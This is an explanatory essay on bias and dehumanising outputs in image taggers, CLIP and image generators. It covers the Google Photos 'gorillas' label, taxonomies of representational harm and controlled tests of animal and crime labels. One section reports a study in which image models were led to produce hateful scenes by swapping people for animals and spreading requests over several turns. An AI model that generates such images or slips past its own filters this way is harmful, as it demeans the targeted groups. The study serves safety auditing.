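# Bias and dehumanising outputs in computer vision systems that classify or depict people and cultures

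## How image systems come to describe and depict people

Computer vision programs recognise what an image shows, describe it in words, or generate a new image from a written request. Many of those images contain people, and the programs have treated some groups much worse than others. In the best-known case, the photo app Google Photos tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". Less conspicuously, some systems regularly tag women doctors as nurses. Researchers and journalists tend to call all of this "bias". Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, argue that the word covers several distinct wrongs, and the categories they use to separate them have become common vocabulary in the field. Applying those categories requires some knowledge of what the systems do and where their words come from.

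### Four kinds of system

Suppose someone photographs a doctor at work. She wears a hijab, has a stethoscope round her neck and stands beside a patient's bed.

An image tagger labels a picture with words for what is important in it. Its developers fix the vocabulary, or label set, in advance. The model scores every word in the set, and the program outputs the words that score high enough, which might be "person", "hospital", "stethoscope" and "nurse". If the developers left out "hijab", no photograph will get that tag, even if it plainly shows one. People rely on taggers when they search their own photo collections or look for images on the web. Taggers also supply alt text, the description that screen-reader software reads aloud to a blind user.

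Katzman and colleagues distinguish tagging from the object recognition used in semi-autonomous cars. A car's software should detect every obstacle, and it may brake without telling anyone. Tags are meant for people to read and pick out what matters, so Katzman and colleagues argue that they express a judgement about what and who is important. In practice, though, taggers usually output the tags with the highest confidence, as Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) note in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*. Google's Vision API was supposed to report relevance and confidence separately, but it gave the same number for both. A tag may therefore appear only because the object was easy to recognise. People reading the tags can't know that, so the tags still come across as a judgement about importance.

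A zero-shot classifier lets users write their own labels each time they use it. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained. Two networks, one that converts images into lists of numbers and one that does the same for text, were trained together to match each image in a batch with its caption. After training on 400 million image-text pairs, CLIP could compare any picture with any phrase. It classifies a picture by choosing the label whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Given a hospital photograph and the labels "a doctor", "a nurse" and "a patient", it returns one of the three. If the user leaves out "a doctor", it returns one of the other two, because the basic procedure cannot answer "neither". Most people never use such a model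 directly, but it runs inside other tools, including image search and filters for sexual content.

CLIP is one kind of vision-language model, and others write sentences. In the captioning systems that Wang and colleagues studied, a vision model first extracts features and labels from the picture. A language model then composes a caption one word at a time, with each word depending on the words before it. It might write, "A nurse in a headscarf stands next to a patient." Because the vocabulary is open, nobody can list every possible caption in advance. A caption also ties adjectives and verbs to particular people and leaves out nearly everything else in the picture, so it can treat people unequally in many ways. Wang and colleagues imagine a system that mentions a paintbrush only when the person holding it has light skin. Either the vision model or the language model can introduce bias. For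 example, once a caption begins "A woman", the language model may complete it from stereotypes in its training text.

Researchers most often justify image captioning by its usefulness to blind people, but it meets their needs less well than this suggests. Wang and colleagues found that the captions in two leading training datasets contain no proper names, and that some in each dataset include phrases like "picture of". Both practices go against guidance for good alt text.

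A text-to-image model does the reverse, generating a picture from a typed prompt such as "a doctor beside a hospital bed". The usual design, diffusion, starts from random visual noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 instead predicts each part of the picture from the parts already generated. Both kinds of model have to fill in details the prompt leaves out. A tagger can omit a doctor's sex, age, skin colour and dress, but a realistic picture of a doctor has to show most of them. People use these models for all kinds of illustrations. According to *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*, 130 million users made more than 700 million images in the first week after OpenAI added its generator to ChatGPT in March 2025.

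### Where the words come from

For about a decade, ImageNet was the field's central source of labelled pictures. Its builders took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, each standing for one concept, so "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine are separate entries. *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018) reports that the full collection held up to 14 million images in almost 21,000 categories. When researchers say they trained a model on ImageNet, they usually mean a smaller competition set with 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images.

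The people who checked ImageNet's labels could only accept or reject them. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes how automated tools gathered images from the web and gave each a provisional label. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then confirmed whether the named thing was in the picture. A worker who saw a hospital photograph labelled "nurse" could not propose "doctor" instead.

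Checking billions of pictures by hand is impractical, so later developers used text that was already on the web. LAION, a family of public datasets, is the best-documented result. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) collected images and their alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then ran CLIP on about 50 billion pairs and removed the around 90% whose image and text matched too weakly. Of the 5.85 billion pairs left, 2.32 billion had English text.

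Alt text is an odd source of training data for image systems. It is meant for people who cannot see the image, but many site owners leave it out or write it to rank higher in search engines, so a photograph of a doctor might enter the dataset captioned "affordable clinic near you". *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text. Of the images that did have it, 10.9% had uninformative text such as "blank".

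The CLIP filter is meant to remove such pairs, but it also introduces bias. Hong and colleagues ran it over CommonPool, a similar collection of 12.8 billion pairs, and found that it discarded material relating to LGBTQ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. It also kept material about Western countries more often than material about other places. Some groups that were already scarce became scarcer. The researchers inferred group membership from words and faces, so the rates are approximate, and the findings suggest rather than show that LAION shares the pattern. However, both datasets used nearly the same procedure, in which one model's match scores determined which pairs later models could learn from.

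Schuhmann and colleagues advised against using LAION-5B in deployed products without carefully studying the resulting models' biases, but developers trained Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, on parts of it. The dataset was taken offline in December 2023, after a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse among its links. LAION has since released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

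### Where choices enter

Data selection is only the first decision that affects how a system describes people. The choice of labels and the score a label needs before the program shows it also matter. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP official photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. With the threshold at 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The model and photographs were the same in both runs, so the associations were already present at 4%, and the threshold determined whether a user would see them.

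Training also involves choices, and the main one is what to reward. Most captioning systems learn to produce the most probable wording given their training captions. Wang and colleagues point out that this yields less varied text than people write, so many different pictures get the same generic sentence. "A woman standing in a room" would be an accurate caption for the doctor, but it would omit her profession and religion.

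Commercial image generators often use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, a practice called prompt revision. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the documentation for its version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3, gives "more diverse and higher-quality images" as the goal. In its example, a user asks for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline, and the rewritten prompt adds a sunset, the Space Needle and snow-covered Mount Rainier. Customers couldn't switch the feature off. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026, but OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes automatic revision in its newer tools as well. A rewriter can also add details about people, such as an ethnicity when the prompt is "a doctor", so a picture's content may depend as much on the rewriter as on the image model.

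The output filter is the last stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes checks on the request before generation and a safety model that inspects the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and about 1.1% of them led to a violation that got past the main model's safeguards undetected. The test categories include sexual content, hate, violence and extremism, but not stereotyping. Stereotyping would be hard to catch with a filter that judges images one at a time, because a single picture of a male doctor breaks no rule and the bias shows only across hundreds of pictures.

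### Which harms these outputs do

Much early work on fairness in machine learning dealt with decisions about loans, jobs and housing. *The Problem With Bias* (Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach, 2017) called the harm in such cases allocative: a system unfairly withholds an opportunity or resource from members of some group. The paper distinguished this from representational harm, which concerns how people see and regard a group. Kate Crawford presented the distinction at a large machine-learning conference that December. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, her example of allocative harm was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harm, she said, "can take place regardless of whether resources are being withheld."

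Representational harm can lead to allocative harm. Crawford cited Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant and sees one may decide against hiring. But Crawford held that linking Blackness with crime does damage even when nobody is hiring. This matters for image systems, which seldom decide who gets a job or loan. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 works in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* and kept both categories. They listed quality-of-service harm separately, for systems that work less well for some groups.

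Within representational harm, Katzman and colleagues identify four types.

- **Reifying** a social group means treating a socially made category as a natural fact that anyone can read from appearance. A classifier that sorts every face into "man" or "woman" does this, even when most people would agree with its answers.
- **Stereotyping** applies an over-general belief about a group, as when a tagger labels the doctor in the photograph "nurse" because she is a woman.
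- **Demeaning** presents members of a group as less worthy of respect. The authors' examples include the gorilla tag, and also the tag "costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes.
- **Erasing** is a failure to recognise a group or the things that matter to its identity. A tagger does this if it has words for Christian objects and none for a menorah.

Katzman and colleagues treat denying people the ability to self-identify as a fifth concern, separate from their four representational harms. A system that tags a non-binary person "man" imposes an identity on that person. This wrongs the individual, who loses some control over how others know them. When it happens in a pattern, it can also contribute to all four of the other harms and to allocative harm. Wang and colleagues instead include the denial of self-identification among five representational harms. Shelby and colleagues list six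 because they separate "alienating" from erasing. Katzman and colleagues count alienation as erasure, and give the example of a suffragist march that a system tags only "people", "walking" and "street".

On this account, the four harms damage a group's standing because the outputs help keep some groups subordinate in society, which affects every member, including those who were never photographed. The best support for this view comes from cases in which every tag is correct. Some taggers tend to describe men by their professions and women by their looks. A woman tagged "long hair" may really have long hair, but anyone who reads enough of the results learns to value men for their work and women for their appearance. Counting only injuries to the people pictured would miss this harm.

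Katzman and colleagues argue this from social theory and history, and they did not test whether tags change anyone's beliefs. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) try to make the claim more exact. Writing about language systems, they separate what a system does (it stereotypes, demeans or erases) from the effect, which is to entrench a harmful social hierarchy. They hold that the entrenchment happens as soon as the system produces the output, while changes in what people believe or feel may come then or later. *Going PLACES* (2026) applies their terms to images, sorting the harms that community testers found in a text-to-image model. The distinction lets a researcher count demeaning outputs without first proving their effect on an audience, but the count alone does not show how much any group's standing has suffered.

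## What makes an output dehumanising

On 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, found that Google Photos had put concert pictures of a friend in a folder called "gorillas". Alciné and his friend are both Black. The app, which Google had launched the month before, sorted photographs into folders by what they showed, and it had recognised his brother's graduation. Alciné wrote "My friend's not a gorilla" on Twitter and posted a screenshot.

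Press accounts describe the folder's contents differently. *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) reports that it held more than 80 photographs of the friend. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), which draws on an interview with Alciné, describes pictures of the two of them together. Google accepted that the label was real. According to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, a senior engineer, Yonatan Zunger, asked within about two hours for permission to examine Alciné's account. According to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015), Google's first fix failed, so it stopped giving any photo the tag. Zunger promised longer-term work on "better recognition of dark skinned faces".

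Eight years later, two former Google employees who had worked on the technology gave a fuller explanation. They told The New York Times, for *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), that Google had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people, and that too few employees had tried the feature before launch for anyone to notice the problem. They may well be right, but they gave no figures. Without knowing how often the app put animal labels on people of each group, outsiders can't tell how much better training data would have helped.

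### The blocked words

Google's stopgap lasted for years. WIRED reporters loaded Google Photos with 40,000 images, many of animals, for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). Searches for pandas and poodles worked well, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company was blocking all four words. Users could still find baboons, gibbons and orangutans by name, and capuchin monkeys if the search left out "monkey". WIRED also uploaded 20 pictures of chimpanzees and gorillas, some of which appeared in searches for "forest" or "zoo".

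The reporters then searched more than 10,000 photographs of people from face-recognition research. Searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs, and a search for "African american" returned a photograph of a grazing antelope.

The New York Times ran a smaller test in 2023, with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. By then searches for baboons and orangutans failed too, so Google had apparently widened the block. Its spokesman said the company had decided that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm." Apple's Photos app gave similar results, and returned pictures for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in them, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Both apps could find lemurs, which are more distant relatives of humans.

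Apple declined to comment, but by 2019 its users had noticed that searching Photos for some primates by name did not find them. The blog post *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019) describes a search for "gorilla" that found nothing in a library containing gorilla photographs. In a support-forum post, *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), another user complained that monkeys appeared under "animals" but not under "monkey".

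Google's software could evidently recognise gorillas. The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018) reports that Google Assistant and the image-recognition service Google sold to businesses named gorillas correctly, while the photo app would not. In 2023 Google Lens, which searches the web from a photograph, responded to a gorilla with pictures of other gorillas but no name. Google seems to have been confident enough to match the animal, but unwilling to show ordinary users the word "gorilla".

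Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, defended removing the label "at least for a while". She told The New York Times that people seldom need to label a gorilla, and that with billions of users even a one-in-a-billion mistake will happen to somebody. Removing the label is a reasonable stopgap, but it does not correct the underlying error. Years after the Photos incident, according to a former employee, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and Google rushed to fix the problem before users got the product.

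Mitchell's reasoning also covers only words that people can do without, and Apple can hardly block searches for "dog". In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (April 2025), the photographer William Damien wrote that searching his iPhone for that word brought up a portrait of his late grandmother, a Black woborn in Ghana who had lived to about a hundred. He had edited the picture to contrast her dark skin with her white clothes, and he suspected that this had caused the error. Only one of his many pictures of her was affected, but he found no way to report the mistake, and unless he deleted the portrait, he would see it whenever he searched for his wife's dog.

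There is little evidence about the gorilla block in 2025 and 2026. Google has since built a search feature called Ask Photos on its Gemini model. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints that it struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. Users say many other simple searches also give it trouble, so the cause could be the old block or ordinary unreliability. Google still appears to block words for other reasons. According to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), a user got no results for "cannabis" or "marijuana", while "hemp" brought up the plants.

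### Similar errors in other products

Flickr, a photo-sharing site that Yahoo then owned, had introduced automatic tags a few weeks before Alciné's post. USA Today reported that Flickr tagged a Black man "ape" and, on another occasion, gave a white woman the same tag. Flickr also tagged a photograph of the Dachau concentration camp "jungle gym". The Guardian found that Flickr, like Google, had apparently dealt with "ape" by deleting the word.

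In September 2021 Facebook apologised for an automated prompt attached to a *Daily Mail* video of Black men in confrontations with white civilians and police officers. The prompt asked viewers whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". Facebook switched off the recommendation feature that produced the prompt.

Apple's "Animal" label is harder to interpret. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril, a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated systems, reports that a Berlin lawyer found his iPhone had put pictures of Black people under "Animal". Kayser-Bril then compared two versions of a cartoon, one with darker-skinned characters. The phone labelled both versions "People" but also labelled the darker one "Animal". Google's Vision service gave only the darker version the label "Mammals". With other cartoon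 characters, darkening the skin usually changed a human label to an animal one.

These comparisons suggest that skin tone made a difference, at least in drawings. But a white colleague of Kayser-Bril's said her children had also been labelled "Animal". Apple did not reply to his questions, and nobody outside the company knows how often the label appeared for anyone.

In an earlier AlgorithmWatch experiment, in April 2020, Google Vision labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". It also labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", but when the experimenters laid a salmon-coloured patch over the hand, the label changed to "monocular". Kayser-Bril reports in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* that the "gun" label was gone within three days.

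Google apologised, but said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and no evidence of systemic bias. Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who tried several images herself, thought the system might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. Her caution was reasonable, because a coloured patch alters contrast and texture as well as skin tone, and two or three pictures can't establish an error rate. Google's finding is also hard to check, because the company gave no numbers.

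### Animals and objects

Being taken for an armed person is insulting and can be dangerous, but it isn't the same as being taken for an ape. *Dehumanization* (2006), by the psychologist Nick Haslam, offers a way to separate the cases by distinguishing two forms of dehumanisation according to which human qualities someone denies to others.

- **Animalistic** dehumanisation denies the qualities that people think set humans apart from animals, such as rationality, self-control, refinement and moral sense. Its targets seem coarse or childlike, and comparisons with apes, dogs or vermin are typical.
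- **Mechanistic** dehumanisation denies the qualities that people think belong to human nature, such as warmth, emotion, individuality and the capacity to act for oneself. Its targets seem cold or interchangeable, like machines or objects.

The gorilla folder is a plain case of the animalistic form. The thermometer label fits neither form. It is a demeaning stereotype that links dark skin with violence, but it still treats the person in the picture as a person. The mechanistic form gets less attention, perhaps because it produces fewer shocking examples. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports an example from outside computer vision, in which participants often associated robots with behaviour that autistic people tend to prefer, such as communicating in text. In image systems, the mechanistic form is most likely to appear in outputs that treat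 a person as a body or a set of parts.

Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2021), in *Person, Human, Neither*, tested whether commercial taggers label everybody as human. They sent 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database to six services: Amazon, Clarifai, Google, Imagga, Microsoft and IBM's Watson. The portraits are standardised, with every sitter wearing a grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. The researchers identified the tags that indicate a human, such as "person", "human" and "people", and counted the portraits that received none of them.

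Amazon and Microsoft tagged all 597 people in the portraits as human. Watson failed to do so for one person, Imagga for eight and Clarifai for twelve. Google gave no human tag to 492.

| Group | Portraits | No human tag from Google | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 57 | 56 | 98% |
| Asian men | 52 | 40 | 77% |
| Black women | 104 | 91 | 88% |
| Black men | 93 | 68 | 73% |
| Latina women | 56 | 56 | 100% |
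| Latino men | 52 | 31 | 60% |
| White women | 90 | 86 | 96% |
| White men | 93 | 64 | 69% |

Barlas and colleagues conclude that the human tag was omitted more often for women and Black people, and that images of Black women had the highest error rates. The conclusion about women holds, since Google left out the tag for 94% of women and 70% of men. The conclusion about race does not hold for Google, which omitted the tag for about 81% of Black people and 82% of white people. Black women account for the most omissions mainly because the database has more pictures of them. Black women also make up five of Imagga's eight misses and Watson's only one, but five of Clarifai's twelve were white women. These numbers are too small to support a general conclusion.

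It is also debatable whether a missing tag dehumanises anyone. Google returned "face" for 482 of the 492 portraits that had no human tag, and anyone who reads "face" will assume that it belongs to a person. Barlas and colleagues worry about this combination because a service that finds faces more readily than people may be better suited to surveillance than to recognising anyone's humanity. That is a fair worry about what developers choose to build, but the researchers define the dehumanisation they are looking for as an explicit declaration, and a missing tag doesn't meet that definition.

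Clarifai's vocabulary included an explicit tag for pictures without people, "no person". The system applied it to two of the 597 portraits, both of Black sitters and both also tagged "face". If the tag had been assigned to two portraits at random, both sitters would have been Black about one time in nine. The two outputs are demeaning in themselves, but they are weak evidence of a racial pattern.

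### Labels that nobody intended

No one at Google meant to compare Alciné's friend to a gorilla. The argument that the label demeaned her anyway has three premises.

1. A label that an app shows to its users has a public meaning.
2. The history of likening Black people to apes fixes the meaning of "gorilla" when it appears on a picture of a Black person.
3. What the label means does not depend on whether anybody intended it.

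The first premise requires only that users read a tag as a description, which they can do without thinking the software has opinions. A sceptic could object that a tag is just the word with the highest score and communicates nothing, but Google put the word at the top of a folder, in ordinary English, for the owner to read. Katzman and colleagues go further and hold that a tag also expresses how people "deserve to be described".

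Nobody reads a score inside a security camera or a content filter, so it has no public meaning, although it can still lead to unfair treatment. A label's meaning depends on how it is used, not just on its dictionary definition. "Mammals", for example, is true of every human being. Kayser-Bril looked at how Google used the word elsewhere, and a quick search suggested that Google applied it only to animals. Used that way, the label classes the people in the picture as animals rather than humans.

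The second premise has a long history. Alciné told WNYC that people had long used such words for Black people, and he traced the comparison to slavery and the selling of human beings like cattle. Kayser-Bril cites scholars such as Christoph Meiners and Louis Agassiz, who claimed in the 18th and 19th centuries that non-white people had a separate origin, which in effect made them another species. Europeans displayed colonised people behind fences or next to animals, and the last such exhibition he lists took place in France in 1994. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) cite psychological research finding that the association with animals persists and can influence how people judge others.

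There is overwhelming historical evidence that "gorilla", "ape" and "monkey" have been used as dehumanising insults, but the evidence for some other labels is weaker. "Animal" is vaguer, and "dog" is an insult in many places but isn't specific to one group. Insults also vary by country, and a list of blocked words covers only the ones its writers know, so a product built in California may repeat an insult in India or Brazil that its developers have never heard of.

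Labelling people as animals can insult one group more than another, even when the error is equally common in both. The white children whose pictures Apple's software labelled "Animal" are a harder problem, because one could argue that an error that happens to everyone is only a mistake. Suppose a tagger puts "Animal" on one photograph in 10,000, whatever the skin colour of the people in it. Anyone who compared error rates would find no bias. White parents whose toddler was mislabelled would probably laugh. Black parents have much less reason to laugh, because people have compared Black people to animals in earnest and used the comparison to justify treating them as property.

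This reply seems right, but its supporters don't always accept one consequence. If an output can be insulting without any difference in rates between groups, then the insult doesn't prove that the rates differ. Alciné's screenshot proves that Google Photos produced a demeaning output, but it doesn't show how often the app labelled white people as animals. Finding that out requires counting, as Radford and colleagues did when they compared how often CLIP gave non-human labels to faces of different races. Much of the public argument about these cases confuses the two claims, with critics treating an insult as proof of disparity and companies treating the absence of disparity as an answer to the insult.

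The reply also makes developers' work harder. They can't treat all errors as equally bad, but a model can't learn which errors are worse from labelled photographs alone. In the labels, mistaking a dog for a seal and mistaking a woman for a gorilla both count only as wrong answers. In 2015 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told WNYC that people would have to explain such mistakes to the machine with thousands or even millions of examples. Models trained on both text and pictures now learn some of this history from what people have written, but they apply it unevenly, as the results below show.

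The third premise is the most contested, and much of the dispute comes from the philosophy of language. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin distinguished illocutionary acts, which people perform in saying something, such as warning, promising or insulting, from perlocutionary acts, which they perform by saying it, such as frightening or offending someone. Corvi and colleagues rely on this distinction when they separate demeaning a group from entrenching a hierarchy.

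Many illocutionary acts seem to require a speaker who intends something. P. F. Strawson argued in 1964 that acts like warning succeed when the hearer recognises what the speaker intends. An image tagger has no intentions, so on this view it can no more insult a person than a parrot can. Saying that it "demeans" someone is then either a figure of speech or a claim about what somebody else has done.

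Google is responsible for the label because it chose the vocabulary, decided to show the labels and launched the feature after too little testing. Its apology suggests that the company thought so too. But no one there chose that word for that picture, so Google's fault looks more like carelessness than insult.

Another possibility is that some acts work by convention, whatever the speaker intends. A referee who awards a goal by mistake has still awarded it. But a referee has authority, and it is doubtful that a photo app has any over who counts as human. Rae Langton proposed in 1993 that pornography can subordinate women as an illocutionary act, by ranking them as inferior, and she recognised that this depends on the authority of those who produce it. Leslie Green and other critics doubted that pornographers have that kind of authority, and a folder name in a photo app has, if anything, less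 than they do.

The argument doesn't depend on speech acts. Premise three requires only that words can have a degrading meaning without anyone intending it. If a storm knocks a few letters off a shop sign and the remaining ones spell a slur, the owner has insulted nobody, though that could change if the owner notices the slur and leaves it up. Even before then, the sign is still degrading to the people who walk past, and everyone can see why it should come down.

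Even so, circumstances affect what a label means. If a program attached random nouns to photographs, "gorilla" on a Black woman's portrait would look like an ugly coincidence. But a tagger's label is presented as a report of resemblance, the same resemblance that racists assert when they make the comparison, so it is worse than a coincidence. Repetition matters too. Metz thinks Alciné might have let a single mislabelled photograph go, but there were more than 80. Alciné did not think someone had typed the word. "I understand HOW this happens," he wrote to Google's engineer. "The problem is moreso on the WHY." The absence of intent reduces the blame and may make the label hurt less, but the label is still harmful.

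### When a user asks for the image

With image generators, by contrast, someone often intends the output to be dehumanising. Chu and colleagues give examples from TikTok, where people posted AI-generated images that used monkeys and gorillas to mock Black people. One used a gorilla in a pink wig to mock Black women and reached 3.9 million views before it was removed.

Blame depends partly on what the user requested. If someone asks for a racist cartoon and gets one, most of the fault is theirs. But when OpenAI's video generator Sora produced animals for a prompt about Dalits, the people at the bottom of the Hindu caste order, the user had not asked for an animal, so the association came from the system. A test that mixed the two kinds of case would confuse following instructions with bias.

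A user's request for a mocking image changes little for the people it mocks. They did not make the request, and others who see the image online don't see the prompt. The generator supplies the drawing skill and most of the detail, so comparing it to a pencil, which also draws whatever its owner likes, understates its contribution. Companies also already refuse many requests, and once a company has a rule against hateful images, it is reasonable to ask whether the rule works.

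Chu and colleagues tested what happens when animals or cartoon figures stand in for the people a hateful image targets, as when Nazi propaganda drew Jews as rats or octopuses. They started with 792 images from the politics board of the forum 4chan and kept the 35 that two annotators, working separately, both judged hateful and that worked as a visual scene without depending on text. These scenes targeted Asian, Black, Jewish and Muslim people. Another 30 hateful images came from Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's media archive. The researchers then had models recreate or edit the scenes, replacing the human figures with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu, a collectible doll.

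Each test ran three times on up to eight models, for 14,250 queries in total. The models produced images for 92.1% of these, and human annotators judged 95.9% of the images hateful. Open models almost never declined a request to generate a scene from text. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was the most restrictive, yet it produced hateful images for 66.6% of those requests, and for 75.3% when the request was spread over two turns of conversation.

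These figures describe how models respond to people who are trying to make hateful pictures. Every query started from a scene the researchers had already selected as hateful, so the 95.9% does not measure how often ordinary users encounter such images. The 14,250 queries reused the same 65 source scenes, which limits the variety of the sample. The annotators had also seen the human versions of the scenes before they judged the animal versions, which may have helped them spot references that a casual viewer would miss. However, the instructions required a recognisable hateful cue in the generated image itself, and annotators agreed on 96% of the images.

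GPT Image 2 produced images for 77.3% of the text requests in Chinese but only 55.8% of those in English, although they described the same scenes. It also refused to draw pigs more often than the other characters. Its safeguards seem to have responded to the wording and the animal's reputation rather than to the hateful content of the scene.

The researchers next gave 4,370 of the hateful images to five detectors, which platforms can use to find such material. GPT-5.5 caught the most, at 73.9%. Gemini 3.1 Flash caught 67.7%, and Q16, an older classifier built on CLIP, caught 57.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 42.5%, and LlavaGuard, a model designed for image safety, caught only 28.0%. All five missed about a tenth of the images.

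The animal disguise explains part of the detectors' failure. Q16 gave one anti-Asian caricature a hatefulness score of 0.734 with a human figure and 0.342 with a cat in the same scene. Chu and colleagues chose such pairs because the detector had failed on them, so the pairs don't show how common the problem is. Some detectors did badly even without the disguise. The researchers dropped two commercial moderation services at the start, after neither flagged any of the 30 original images with human figures.

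A simple three-step procedure improved detection considerably. One model describes the scene, a second step replaces the animals in the description with people, and a third judges the result. This caught 92.7% of the hateful images in a separate test set, against 69.2% for a version that skipped the rewriting. It wrongly flagged only 3 of 3,650 harmless pictures. A small model trained for the task caught 97.2% of the hateful images. The harmless pictures were mostly everyday or cheerful scenes, so the test does not show how the detectors would handle something like *Maus*, Art Spiegelman's comic about the Holocaust, which draws Jews as mice to remember them.

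The rewriting step also shows that the audit covers hatred conveyed by caricatured features, props and settings rather than by the choice of animal. Cats and rabbits have no particular history as insults, and putting people back into these scenes makes the hateful details easier to see. In the gorilla folder, the animal itself was the insult, so a procedure that replaced the gorilla with a woman at a concert would miss it.

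## Animal and criminal labels in controlled tests

To compare how often different groups receive insulting labels, researchers need a fixed set of pictures and a fixed list of labels. Most who have done this used CLIP or open models of the same design, and added words like "gorilla" and "criminal" to the list to see which faces the model would assign them to. Their results depend on a calculation that can give one label a probability near 100% even when it scores only slightly higher than the others.

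### How the classifier reaches a percentage

Radford and colleagues describe the calculation in four steps.

1. CLIP's two networks turn the picture and each label into lists of numbers. Users normally put the label into a sentence first, such as "A photo of a criminal."
2. The program computes the cosine similarity between the picture's list and each label's list. This measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction: identical directions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.
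3. The program multiplies each similarity by a fixed number, usually 100. CLIP learned this multiplier in training, and the researchers capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable.
4. A function called softmax turns the results into percentages that add up to 100. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each result and divides by the total.

In symbols, if *s*ᵢ is the picture's similarity to label *i*, that label's share is exp(100*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(100*s*ⱼ).

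In an invented example with two labels, a portrait has a similarity of 0.22 to "human being" and 0.24 to "suspicious person". Multiplying by 100 gives scores of 22 and 24. Since *e*² is about 7.4, the second label gets 7.4 times the share of the first, and the output is 12% "human being" and 88% "suspicious person". Without the multiplication, the split would have been 49.5% to 50.5%.

Multiplying the similarity scores by 100 makes the top label look more certain without changing which label ranks first. A 0.02 lead for an insulting label might come from the lighting or the label's wording, but the multiplication makes it look like a confident classification.

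Suppose the user adds a third label, "person in a grey T-shirt", and the portrait's similarity to it is 0.27. The new label gets 95%, while "suspicious person" drops to 5% and "human being" to less than 1%, even though the portrait's similarity to "suspicious person" hasn't changed. The percentages only compare the labels the user supplied, and they add up to 100 however badly all of them fit.

### OpenAI's test of CLIP

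Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a set of face photographs designed to balance age, gender and perceived race. They used 21 labels. Fourteen combined one of FairFace's seven racial categories with a gender, as in "black woman". The researchers added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

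CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the pictures (confidence interval 4.6% to 5.4%). It gave a crime label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women.

| FairFace category | Non-human label | Crime label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

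Black faces received animal labels, the most dehumanising kind, more than two and a half times as often as white faces. They received them almost twice as often as Indian faces, the group with the next highest rate.

The crime labels followed a different order, with White faces receiving them most often and Black faces fourth most often. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), a shorter OpenAI paper on the same test, reports the same figures under the same headings, which makes it less likely that this surprising order comes from mixed-up columns.

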